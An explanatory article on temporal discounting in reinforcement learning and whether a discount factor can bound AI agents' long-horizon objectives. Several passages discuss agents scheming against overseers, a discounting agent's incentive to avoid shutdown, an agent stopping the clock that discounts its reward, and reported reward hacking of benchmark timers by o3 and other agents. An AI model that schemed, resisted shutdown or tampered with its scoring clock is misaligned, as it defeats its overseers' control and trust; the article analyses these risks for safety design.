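# Temporal discounting as a way to bound the long-horizon objectives of AI agents

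## What does it mean for an AI agent to discount the future?

Temporal discounting means giving a reward or a harm less weight the later it comes. Economists use it to describe how people save, borrow and wait, and policy analysts use it to weigh costs today against benefits decades away. In artificial intelligence, the standard mathematical model of an agent that learns from rewards includes a single number that sets how far ahead the agent looks. Some AI safety writers want to use this number as a safeguard, arguing that an agent that cares little about the distant future has little reason to pursue long schemes against the people who oversee it.

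### The discounted sum

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward. Its objective covers the whole stream of rewards to come, and the usual way to turn a stream into one number is the discounted sum, or return:

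G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. When chance affects the outcome, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent with γ near zero is short-sighted, while one with γ near one values later rewards more strongly. Suppose an agent can have 10 units of reward at the next step or 12 units two steps after that. At γ = 0.9 the later reward counts for 12 × 0.81 = 9.72, so the agent takes the 10. At γ = 0.95 it counts for 10.83, so the agent waits for the 12.

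Because the weights fall by the same proportion at every step, this is exponential discounting, which mathematicians call geometric when time is discrete. The proportion itself, 1 − γ, is the discount rate, so a high rate means a low discount factor. (Some textbooks confusingly give the name "discount rate" to γ.)

A discount factor γ is easier to understand when converted to a half-life or an effective horizon. The half-life is the number of steps after which a reward's weight has halved. Solving γⁿ = ½ gives n = ln 2 / −ln γ, which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. For γ = 0.99 it is 100. This is also the sum of all the weights, so one unit of reward at every step forever is worth the same as 100 units now.

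| Discount factor | Half-life (steps) | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.37 |

The word "horizon" can be misleading because rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, where the horizon is 100 steps, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps that covers all but a chosen small share of the weight. At γ = 0.99, covering 99% of the weight takes 459 steps.

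Discounting is applied per step, so its effect in clock time depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, the half-life is just over a minute if a step lasts a second, and about ten weeks if it lasts a day. If a designer shortens the step without changing γ, the agent becomes more short-sighted in clock time.

### Where the model came from

The formula is older than reinforcement learning. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1937 in "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Earlier economists had used many factors to explain waiting and saving. In 1834, John Rae listed concern for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasures. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) recount in their review, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Samuelson's model combined all of these into one parameter, the discount rate.

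*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure how much satisfaction people get from income, and used choices over time as an instrument for this rather than trying to explain how people treat the future. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money, spreads the spending over a period and earns interest on whatever is left. If this person maximises a discounted sum of momentary satisfactions, and the discount rate is known, an observer can work back from the pattern of spending to the satisfaction that each level of income brings. Samuelson made the discount rate constant "for simplicity". He also noticed that a person who discounts at a constant rate and reconsiders at every moment will keep making the choices planned at the start.

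Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise a sum of this form, and he disavowed any link between the utility in his model and welfare. Economists adopted the model anyway, and Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans derived the model from superficially plausible axioms, which strengthened its standing, although he did not defend it as realistic or as a guide to how people ought to choose.

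This history matters for AI because the standard formula can be mistaken for a requirement of rationality, an error that Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) warn against in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. Economists define a rational agent as one that has complete and transitive preferences and acts to maximise them, and many ways of weighting the future fit that definition. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that economists chose exponential discounting because it is tractable.

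Reinforcement learning inherited the same formula from work on a different problem. If a machine runs forever, its total reward is infinite whether it earns one unit per step or two, so the plain sum cannot rank the better policy above the worse. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace two early solutions. In 1960, Ronald Howard compared policies by their long-run average reward per step. In 1962, David Blackwell took up the discounted sum, which Richard Bellman had studied before him. Unlike the discounted sum, the long-run average is unaffected by temporary differences in reward, so two policies that end in the same routine score the same no matter how much reward one of them lost along the way.

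Discounting also makes it easier to compute how good each situation is. The return from the current step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, and an algorithm can use this relation to revise its estimates. When the algorithm knows how its environment works, each round of revision multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge on the right values from any starting point. At γ = 0.99, 459 rounds reduce the error to below 1% of its initial size. Without discounting, this guarantee no longer holds. When the agent must learn from noisy experience, a lower γ also reduces the noise in its estimates, because distant rewards add much of that noise, but giving those rewards less weight biases the estimates.

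Discounting keeps the sum finite, but it can change which action is best. Suppose a robot incurs a penalty of 1 for every step it spends idle, and can end all further penalties by making one effort with a penalty of 20. Without discounting, the total penalty for idling forever is infinite, so the robot should make the effort. At γ = 0.9, idling forever has a total penalty of only 10, so the robot never moves. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) treats discounting in such problems as a risky heuristic and favors ending the penalties once the agent reaches its goal, which keeps the sum finite without γ.

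### Why discount at all?

One formula thus serves several purposes, and an argument for discounting for one purpose may not support it for another. Frederick and colleagues therefore distinguish time discounting, which covers any reason for caring less about a later consequence, from time preference, which is a preference for utility now over utility later. Pure time preference gives welfare less weight only because it comes later. Someone with this preference would rather have a pleasant afternoon this week than an equally pleasant and equally certain one next year.

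Much of what looks like time preference is doubt about surviving long enough to receive later rewards. An agent that has a 1% chance of ending at each step, and maximises its undiscounted reward until then, makes the same choices as an immortal agent with γ = 0.99. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) offers this as a philosophical justification for exponential discounting, where the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and places no value on what follows. But the equivalence holds only while the agent cannot control its chance of ending. An agent that discounts because someone may switch it off can extend its future by making that less likely, which gives it a motive to avoid shutdown that pure time preference does not. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a model in which an agent with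 γ of about 0.99 has a strong incentive to remove even a 1% risk of shutdown per step. It therefore makes a large difference to safety whether a discount factor represents pure time preference or the risk of being shut down.

Growing wealth is another reason to discount the future. If people will be richer in fifty years, an extra thousand dollars will benefit them less than it would benefit people now, so a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally should still count the later dollars for less. Similarly, Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent free to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, whatever its own time preferences. Both arguments concern money and goods, and they do not apply to an AI agent's reward if that reward already measures what the agent ultimately values, because a unit of reward is then worth the same at any date.

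The last reason for discounting, and probably the most common in practice, is mathematical convenience. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor γ "artificial" when nothing in the task calls for one and the researcher adds it to make the sums finite or the learning stable. An artificial γ is part of the solution method, not a judgement that later outcomes matter less, and its presence in a training algorithm does not show that the trained system prefers earlier outcomes.

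### The safety proposal

Some people want AI agents to discount the future for safety reasons, because an agent that deceives its overseers or gathers power usually has to prepare, wait and accept some loss before it gains anything. The forum essay *Can time preferences make AI safe?* describes deception as sacrificing present and near-future utility for a much larger amount later. It proposes a question-answering system whose utility drops to zero at a set point in the future and stays there. A plot whose benefits would arrive after that point is worth nothing to the system, however capable it is. The essay suggests that the system might even describe the plot to its operators, if doing so earned reward before the cutoff.

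Exponential discounting has a softer version of the same effect. Suppose an agent gets one unit of reward per step from honest work. It could instead pursue a scheme that yields nothing for 500 steps and then R units per step forever. The scheme beats honest work only if R exceeds 1/γ⁵⁰⁰. At γ = 0.999 that threshold is about 1.6, so a modest improvement over honest work is enough. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 152, and at γ = 0.9 it has 23 digits. Similar arithmetic underlies estimates of how many half-lives a takeover of the world would have to take before it stopped being worthwhile.

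Discounting is appealing because designers would only have to set one number, rather than list every forbidden scheme or make the agent less intelligent. Lattimore and Hutter describe this number as an explicit way to adjust the agent's myopia. Designers could raise it as their trust in the agent grew.

Yet the result depends heavily on how much reward the agent gives up while plotting. If it can plot on the side and lose only 1% of its honest reward over those 500 steps, the threshold at γ = 0.99 falls from 152 to about 2.5. If it loses nothing, any later improvement makes the scheme worthwhile, because an exponential weight never reaches zero. Discounting therefore deters slow schemes that sacrifice a lot of reward much more than it deters schemes that sacrifice little.

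### What "bounded" can mean

People who favour discounting often say that it keeps an agent's objective bounded, but this can be a stronger or weaker claim depending on what they mean by "bounded". In the mathematical sense, it means that the total value is finite. If no single reward exceeds some ceiling, the discounted sum cannot exceed that ceiling divided by 1 − γ, or 100 times the ceiling at γ = 0.99. A finite total makes policies comparable, but it is a weak safety property because the total is still finite at γ = 0.999999, where the effective horizon is a million steps.

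Limiting how far ahead an agent cares is a stronger requirement than having weights fall over time, because rewards beyond a certain point must have no weight at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe two sets of weights that meet this requirement. Under a constant horizon, the agent cares only about the next H steps, and this window moves forward as time passes. This is delay-based discounting, since weights depend only on how far a reward is from the present. Under a fixed lifetime, the agent cares only about rewards up to a set date. This is date-based discounting, since each date keeps the same weight as time passes. Exponential weights never reach zero, so a large enough reward can always make up for its distance. Falling weights don't even guarantee that the total is finite. Hyperbolic weights, such as 1/(1 + kt) for a delay t and a positive constant k, fall quickly at first but then so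 slowly that a steady reward adds up to infinity.

Most people worried about AI want agents to have limited side effects, but neither a finite total reward nor a short time horizon ensures this. For example, suppose an agent runs a dam for ten minutes and earns reward for the power it generates. Its total reward is finite, and nothing that happens after the ten minutes affects it. The agent may still open every gate in the first minute, causing a flood that reaches the valley after the ten minutes are over and so doesn't reduce its reward.

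The proposal must also meet two demands unrelated to schemes: time consistency and temporal impartiality. An agent is time-consistent if, without new information, it never prefers to depart from its earlier plan. Among delay-based weights, only exponential ones guarantee this in every environment. Temporal impartiality is the view that equal welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. An agent violates it by giving people's later welfare less weight merely because it is later.

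## When does discounting keep an agent's objective bounded?

If the reward at each step is at most R, the discounted total is at most R times the sum of the weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + … . Multiplying S by γ gives the same series without the leading 1, so γS = S − 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). The discounted total is therefore at most R/(1 − γ).

The same calculation bounds the value of the distant future. The weights after step H are the original series multiplied by γᴴ, so everything after step H is worth at most γᴴ·R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, everything after step 1,000 is worth at most about 0.004, out of a possible 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two plans that coincide for the first 1,000 steps differ in value by at most about 0.004. The agent will not give up more than about 0.004 of reward at the next step to change anything after step 1,000.

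Researchers use this limit to cut endless problems short. *High-confidence error estimates for learned value functions* (2018) stops a simulated run once the remaining rewards can't change the estimate by more than a chosen error. Without discounting, the run may have to continue until the task ends. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) replaces an endless game between several learning agents with an L-step game. If each player's loss per step is at most 1, this changes each player's total loss by at most γᴸ/(1 − γ).

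A designer can limit the agent's horizon without knowing the reward ceiling R precisely. At γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the discounted value of all remaining rewards falls below 0.01 after 917 steps. If R is a million, this takes 2,292 steps. Each tenfold increase in R adds only about 229 steps, but the argument fails if rewards have no ceiling.

### Rewards that grow

An agent that accumulates money, machines or computing power may be able to earn more reward at each step than at the one before. Suppose its reward starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1 + g per step. The discounted reward then changes by a factor of γ(1 + g) per step, so growth has the same effect on the sum as a higher discount factor. The total is 1/(1 − γ(1 + g)) if γ(1 + g) is below 1, and infinite otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the total becomes infinite once growth reaches about 1.01% per step.

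| Growth in reward per step | γ(1 + g) at γ = 0.99 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 0.99495 | 198 |
| 1% | 0.9999 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 1.0098 | infinite |

No real growth continues forever, so an infinite total is an idealisation. But even growth that eventually stops can change the agent's priorities. With growth of 2% per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the reward 1,000 steps from now counts for about 17,000 times as much as the next one. Such an agent gives the most weight to rewards at the end of the growth period, even if its discount factor alone makes it seem short-sighted.

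The speed of light rules out growth at a fixed percentage over very long periods. Anything that spreads at a constant speed reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses cubic growth to model the value of a civilisation that settles other star systems. The model also includes a constant chance per year of some event, such as a catastrophe, that wipes out the effect of today's choices. This risk acts as an exponential discount on later value. Tarsney points out that any positive exponential discount rate eventually outweighs cubic growth, so the expected value is finite even if the universe never ends.

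This happens because a cubic reward grows by a smaller percentage at each step. By step 300 the growth is about 1% per step, which a discount factor of 0.99 cancels, and after that the discounted rewards shrink. The total is finite but can still be very large. If the reward at step n is n³, the total at γ = 0.99 is about 594 million, and half of it comes after step 365. A constant reward of 1 gives a total of 100, half of it after step 69. Raising γ to 0.999 multiplies the effective horizon by ten and the cubic total by about ten thousand.

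Tarsney uses proton decay to show that a finite sum may mean little in practice. Physicists suspect, but have not confirmed, that protons decay with a half-life of 10³⁰ years or more. With a half-life of 10³⁰ years, decay would destroy resources at a rate of about 7 × 10⁻³¹ per year. (Tarsney gives 7 × 10⁻²⁹, apparently a slip.) That rate guarantees a finite total but makes no practical difference to a choice about the next million years.

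Cubic growth may also be the wrong assumption for the near term. Software that copies itself, or factories that build factories, could grow exponentially for many half-lives before physical limits slow them down. Tarsney's case for modest growth rests partly on the fact that human welfare levels off as a person consumes more. An AI agent's reward does not level off in this way if it is proportional to the number of goods the agent produces.

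### Weights that fall too slowly

With hyperbolic weights, the discounted total of a steady reward grows very slowly. If the weights are 1/(1 + t) and the reward is 1 at every step, the total is about 5.2 after 100 steps, 9.8 after 10,000 and 14.4 after a million. Each doubling of the number of steps adds roughly 0.69, so the total eventually passes any limit.

Lattimore and Hutter make the total finite by raising the denominator to a power β greater than 1, which gives weights of 1/(1 + kt)^β. With k = 1, a constant reward of 1 adds up to about 1.6 if β = 2 and 10.6 if β = 1.1. The total is finite for any β above 1, but a β close to 1 spreads the weight over a very long period. At β = 1.1, covering 99% of the weight takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ steps, compared with 459 for exponential discounting at γ = 0.99. This method also limits growing rewards less effectively than exponential discounting does.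 Cubic growth requires β above 4, and no power is large enough for a reward that grows by a fixed percentage per step.

An agent's reach can keep growing even when its discount weights have a finite total. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers date-based weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) for the reward at step k, which add up to exactly 1. When the agent is at step k, half of the remaining weight lies more than about k steps ahead, so it looks roughly 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000 and roughly a million at step 1,000,000. Hutter sees this as an advantage because the designer does not have to choose a timescale in advance, but it is a serious drawback for a designer who wants the agent's reach to stay short. He compares the pattern to the way people seldom plan further ahead than their own age.

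### Enormous rewards that come soon

Discounting reduces the value of a reward only because of its delay, so it does not protect against a tiny chance of an enormous reward at the next step. The classic example is the St Petersburg game. The prize starts at 2 and doubles each time a fair coin lands heads, and the player wins the prize when the coin first lands tails. The chance of winning 2 is one half, the chance of winning 4 is one quarter, and so on. Each possible prize therefore adds 1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the game as a way to exploit an AI agent, because an agent that values money in proportion to its amount would pay any finite price to play.

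Whether discounting keeps the game's value finite depends on how long the game takes and how fast the prizes grow. If each flip takes one step and the player collects the prize at the end, prizes that need more flips come later. At γ = 0.99, the game is then worth 100. But if each head triples the prize, the expected contribution of each further flip grows by a factor of 1.5. A discount factor of 0.99 cannot offset that growth, so the value is infinite again. If a computer settles the whole game within the first step, every prize has a weight of 1, so discounting has no effect and even the original game has infinite value.

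The problem can arise even when all sums are finite. In "Pascal's mugging", someone threatens an agent with an astronomical loss unless it hands over a small amount of resources. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and a stranger who threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale. Even if the AI gives the threat a 10⁻¹² chance of being real, giving in may maximise its expected paperclips. Suppose the threat is to destroy 10¹⁵ units of reward at the next step. The expected loss is 1,000 units, ten times the discounted total that an agent with γ = 0.99 would get from earning one unit per step forever. Delaying the loss by 687 steps would reduce its expected value to about 1, but the mugger can choose an earlier date.

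Such gambles arise even if nobody offers them. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) studies an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce. The agent's utility depends on what it perceives and has no upper limit. De Blanc proves that every policy then has infinite or undefined expected utility. The proof constructs a sequence of possible environments in which utility grows faster than probability shrinks. This is possible because a short program can describe an enormous number, so an environment that provides that much utility does not have to be correspondingly improbable. Infinitely many of these environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum does not converge.

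A discounted sum of unbounded non-negative rewards falls under this theorem, because a single early reward can be arbitrarily large. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown, in a similar setting, that the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded. De Blanc considers other remedies, such as ruling out some environments or making utility depend on something other than perception, but suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest.

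So an agent needs a ceiling on reward in addition to a discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, an event with a chance of 10⁻¹² can change the expected total by at most 10⁻¹⁰, so the mugger's threat becomes negligible. But the agent treats all outcomes above the ceiling as equally good. If rescuing a thousand people in one step earns the maximum reward, the agent has no reason to rescue a million instead. A very high ceiling avoids this problem but makes the agent more vulnerable to muggings.

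### Why an undiscounted agent may have no best plan

Without discounting, an agent may always be able to improve its plan by waiting longer. Hutter gives an example in which the agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the step at which it chooses to act. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, acting at step 100 earns 0.99, and every later step earns slightly more. No step is best, so an agent that always waits for a larger reward never acts and gets nothing.

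Discounting reduces a reward's value the longer the agent waits for it. At γ = 0.99, the agent does best by acting at step 10 or step 11, which tie exactly with a discounted value of 0.82. At γ = 0.999, the best time to act is step 32.

In Hutter's example the agent can at least get very close to the highest possible reward, but sometimes even this is impossible. Suppose an agent can wait as many steps as it likes and then earn one unit per step for as many steps as it waited. Its undiscounted total equals the length of the wait, so for any plan, another earns a million units more. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the best plan is to wait 69 steps, which is one half-life, for a value of 25.

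Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy always exists if the weights have a finite sum, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step. The proof relies on the limited value of the distant future. Two policies that agree for long enough have almost the same value, so changing what happens later and later cannot produce an endless series of improvements. If the sum is infinite, they have to restrict the environment instead, by assuming that the expected value still to come fades to zero.

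The other conditions matter too. If an agent can name any whole number n and receive 1 − 1/n at once, it has infinitely many actions and no best one, because a larger n always gives a larger reward. If it holds an asset that grows by 2% per step without limit and can sell it only once, then even at γ = 0.99 it always gains by waiting another step, so it never sells. This happens because its reward has no upper bound.

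### Steps and real time

All these limits are in steps, so a designer who wants to limit an agent's reach in hours or years has to decide how steps relate to time. This choice is hard to avoid for an agent in the physical world because physical systems keep changing while the agent decides (De Asis and Sutton, 2024, *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*).

If every step has the same length, the discount factor can simply be set per unit of time. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) does this by using γ^δ for a step of length δ, where γ is the discount factor per unit of time. Suppose γ is 0.99 per second and the agent makes ten decisions per second. The factor per step is then 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999, and the effective horizon stays at about 100 seconds. Applying 0.99 at every step would shrink it to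 about 10 seconds. The paper also multiplies each reward by the length of the step. Otherwise an agent that acts ten times as often could collect ten times the reward in the same period, and a ceiling on reward per step would not limit its reward per second.

This correction makes learning harder. When steps are very short, a single action barely affects the total, and small errors in the agent's estimates can hide the difference between a good action and a bad one. Tallec and colleagues found that two standard learning algorithms failed with short steps even with a correctly adjusted discount factor, and they designed another that worked much better.

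Many AI agents take actions that last very different amounts of time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine business, every action moves the clock forward, and a single command lets the agent wait until the next day. *CoffeeBench* (2026), which simulates an economy of six firms, has a similar waiting command. Its business commands take 30 simulated minutes each, with at most 20 per day, while writing notes takes no simulated time.

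If a designer applied a discount factor of 0.99 per action in *CoffeeBench*, whose main runs last 90 days, an agent that issued 20 commands a day would reach the end after 1,800 actions, when rewards would have a weight of about 10⁻⁸. An agent that only waited would reach it after 90 actions, when the weight would be about 0.4. Discounting per action therefore penalises activity more than delay. If the agent had a command to wait a year, a reward a year away would be only one step further off, and longer waits would let it pursue rewards arbitrarily far in the future. Discounting by the time the agent is active has the same flaw, because an agent that arranges to be switched off for a year skips that year's discounting.

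The remedy is to discount by elapsed time. In a semi-Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, actions can take different amounts of time. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses this model for extended courses of action, such as crossing a room to reach a hallway. If an action takes k units of time, the agent discounts each reward received during the action according to when it arrives, and multiplies the value of everything afterward by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 per day, a year's wait multiplies later value by 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, whether the agent waits in one action or in 365.

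When the length of an action is uncertain, the agent averages the discount weights over the possible lengths, so it favours an uncertain wait for a reward over a certain wait of the same average length. Suppose an action is equally likely to take 1 day or 729 days. Its average length is 365 days, but the average weight on what follows is about 0.5, nearly twenty times the weight after a certain wait of 365 days. If a scheme has a fair chance of succeeding early, judging it by its average length can therefore overstate how strongly discounting deters it.

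### Faster agents and unreliable clocks

Discounting by elapsed time limits how far ahead an agent looks, but not how much it can do in that time. An agent with a discount half-life of one hour can make ten times as many decisions in that hour if its hardware becomes ten times faster. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) shows that a language model's speed can matter more than its size. It tested models of different sizes on text-based games with a fixed limit on real time. In one game, a model with 8 billion parameters beat models with 14 and 32 billion when the game responded instantly, because it could take more turns. When each response took about 50 seconds, all the models took a similar number of turns and the largest did best. Faster hardware should therefore help an agent most with work done entirely on computers, and much less with work that depends on deliveries, construction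 or replies from people. A designer who chooses a half-life in seconds may need to shorten it whenever the agent gets faster.

The agent also needs some way to tell the time. Ma and colleagues gave models a timer and allowed them 75% of their usual time on competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the timer on every problem but finished only a third of them on time. An 8-billion-parameter model the researchers had trained to manage its time finished 53% on time.

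If an agent's reward depends on a clock, the agent has an incentive to tamper with the clock. Suppose a program outside the agent reads a clock, discounts each reward by 0.99 per second and sends the agent the result. The agent can earn one unit per second, so honest work is worth 100 in total. If it spends 50 seconds earning nothing while it finds a way to stop the clock, every later reward keeps a weight of 0.605. After about 166 more seconds, its total exceeds 100 and continues to grow without limit. A low discount factor is a weak deterrent because the scheme is quick and the agent benefits almost immediately.

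AI models have already interfered with clocks that determine their scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3, when asked to write a fast program, kept the scoring system from measuring the program's real running time. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can speed up code for graphics processors, also reports that agents bypassed its timing mechanism. Neither case involved a discount factor, but an agent whose rewards are discounted according to a clock would have a similar incentive, since a false time reading would raise its score.

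To make the clock harder to alter, *Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes special hardware that gets the time from a physical process the agent cannot change, perhaps radioactive decay. This would protect the source of the time signal, but the agent might still interfere with the signal on its way to the program that calculates the reward.

Designers could instead give the agent an objective that refers to actual time and treats the clock only as evidence of it. The agent would then gain nothing by stopping the clock, because later rewards would still be discounted just as heavily, and it would lose information it needs for planning. But designers would have to make sure that training produces an agent that cares about actual time rather than the clock reading. As long as the clock is accurate, the two objectives reward exactly the same behaviour.

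## Which forms of discounting keep plans consistent over time?

Many people who are offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days choose to wait the extra day. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, many of the same people take the $100, even though they have learned nothing new about the money and only the delays have changed. Lattimore and Hutter use this reversal to illustrate time inconsistency.

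Hyperbolic weights produce this pattern. Suppose a person gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + 0.2t). When the $100 is 30 days away and the $110 is 31 days away, the $100 counts for 100/7, or 14.3, and the $110 counts for 110/7.2, or 15.3, so the person plans to wait. On the day the $100 is available, it counts for 100 and the $110 for only 91.7. The two payments count equally, at 50 each, when the $100 is five days away, and after that the person prefers the $100.

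The switch happens because an extra day of delay matters less the further off it is. An extra day cuts the weight of a payment due today by 17%, but the weight of a payment due in 30 days by less than 3%. With exponential weights, the $110 counts for 1.1γ times as much as the $100, whether the payments are a day or a year away. A person with γ = 0.95 per day always prefers the $110, and a person with γ = 0.9 always prefers the $100, so neither changes their plan as the payments get closer.

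Even one irregular step in the discount weights can cause a preference reversal. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, weights fall exponentially except for one extra drop between the present and the next period. *Function-coherent gambles* (Wheeler, 2025) gives the example of a household with a discount factor of 0.95 per month and an extra drop of 30% for anything not immediate. The household prefers $100 now to $120 in a month, because the later payment is worth only $79.80 to it now. But it prefers $120 in 13 months to $100 in 12 months, valuing them at about $43.10 and $37.80, because the extra drop reduces both payments by the same 30%.

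### Strotz's theorem

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied a person who must spread a fixed stock of goods over a period and can reconsider the plan at any time. He proved that if discount weights depend only on delay, they must be exponential for the person to always confirm the earlier plan.

The proof starts from the condition that, in the best plan, an extra unit of spending adds the same discounted satisfaction on every date. Otherwise the person could gain by moving a unit from one date to another. When the person reconsiders, the old plan is still best only if the relative weights of the remaining dates have not changed. In Strotz's illustration, a constant discount rate gives 1957 the same weight relative to 1958 whether the person is deciding in 1956 or in 1957.

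Suppose someone has 110 units to spend over three days, and satisfaction is the logarithm of each day's spending. The best plan divides the units in proportion to each day's discount weight. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is to spend 60, 30 and 20. The next morning 50 units are left, but the weights for the remaining two days are now 1 and 1/2, so the person spends 33 instead of the planned 30 and leaves 17. With exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, the plan is 63, 31 and 16, and on the second morning the person still divides the remaining 47 units into 31 and 16.

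Strotz's theorem restricts the shape of the discount weights but not how steeply they fall. An agent is consistent with γ = 0.5, with γ = 0.999999, or even with no discounting, provided its totals stay finite. A time-consistent agent can therefore still have a long horizon.

### The general rule

Strotz also noticed that people can weight a future pleasure by its delay or by its date. He might value champagne on 26 September less because the day is months away, or more because it is his birthday. As the day approaches, the delay shrinks but the date doesn't change. His theorem applies to weights based on delay, and Lattimore and Hutter extend it to weights that can depend on the date, the delay or both.

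Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, at each time k, its weights for all remaining dates are its original weights multiplied by a single constant:

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onward.

One direction of the proof is short. Multiplying all of an agent's remaining weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every remaining plan by that number, so the ranking of the plans does not change and the agent has no reason to switch.

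Conversely, if the ratio between an agent's weights on two future dates changes, the agent will reverse its preference between some pair of rewards on those dates. Suppose it initially gives the dates weights of 0.8 and 0.4, but by time k those weights have become 0.9 and 0.3. At time k, it can choose either a reward of 0.49 on the earlier date or a reward of 1 on the later date. By its original weights, the later reward is better, by 0.4 to 0.392. By its weights at time k, the earlier reward is better, by 0.441 to 0.3, so the agent abandons its plan. A consistent agent must therefore preserve the ratio between its weights on every pair of remaining dates, which means that all these weights change by the same factor.

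If weights depend only on delay, consistency requires exponential discounting, a result known as Strotz's theorem. To prove it, let w(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away. One step later, a reward that was n + 1 steps away is n steps away, so its weight has changed from w(n + 1) to w(n). Plans stay consistent only if every reward's weight changes by the same factor α, so w(n) = α · w(n + 1) for all n. Each weight is therefore γ = 1/α times the one before it, which gives w(n) = w(0) · γⁿ, the formula for exponential discounting.

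An agent that cares only about its immediate reward is a borderline case. It has no preferences about later steps, so its later choices can't contradict what it preferred earlier. It is still inconsistent under Lattimore and Hutter's definition, because it is at first indifferent between options that it later ranks.

### Weights fixed to dates

The general rule leaves designers much more freedom than Strotz's theorem does. They can choose any list of weights, attach each one to a date and never change the weights. The constant αₖ is then always 1, so the agent is consistent.

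Even hyperbolic weights keep plans consistent if they are tied to fixed calendar dates. Suppose an agent starts on day 0 and assigns each day t a fixed weight of 1/(1 + 0.2t). It prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, and it still does when day 30 arrives, because day 30 still has a weight of 1/7 and day 31 a weight of 1/7.2. But if its operators restart it on day 30 and reset its calendar to day 0, it will take the $100. Date-based consistency therefore depends on the agent keeping the same calendar for as long as it operates.

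Such an agent also becomes more patient as it ages. One more day of delay cuts a reward's weight by 17% on day 0 but by only 0.1% on day 1,000. Hutter's date-based weights have the same drawback. A designer who wants a consistent agent whose reach stays constant has to use exponential weights, because a constant reach means that the weights depend only on delay.

### The agent that always waits

Moving-window discounting is not exponential, and Lattimore and Hutter show that it can fail badly, even though it may look like the safest kind because it gives no weight to anything beyond the window. In their example, an agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes. The reward is 1/2 if it collects immediately, 2/3 if it waits one step, and (t + 1)/(t + 2) if it waits t steps.

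Suppose the agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. At the start it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to collect the 2/3. One step later it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. The same happens with a longer window. If the window is 100 steps, the agent always plans to collect at the end of it, but the end moves one step later with every step the agent waits, so it never collects.

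The undiscounted agent in Hutter's similar example waited forever because it had no best plan, whereas the moving-window agent has a best plan at every step but abandons it at the next step.

An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values waiting t steps at 0.9ᵗ × (t + 1)/(t + 2). This value is 0.5 for collecting immediately, 0.6 for waiting one step, 0.6075 for two steps and 0.583 for three, so the agent plans to collect at t = 2. At that step, it compares 0.75 for collecting now with 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for waiting another step, and collects as planned.

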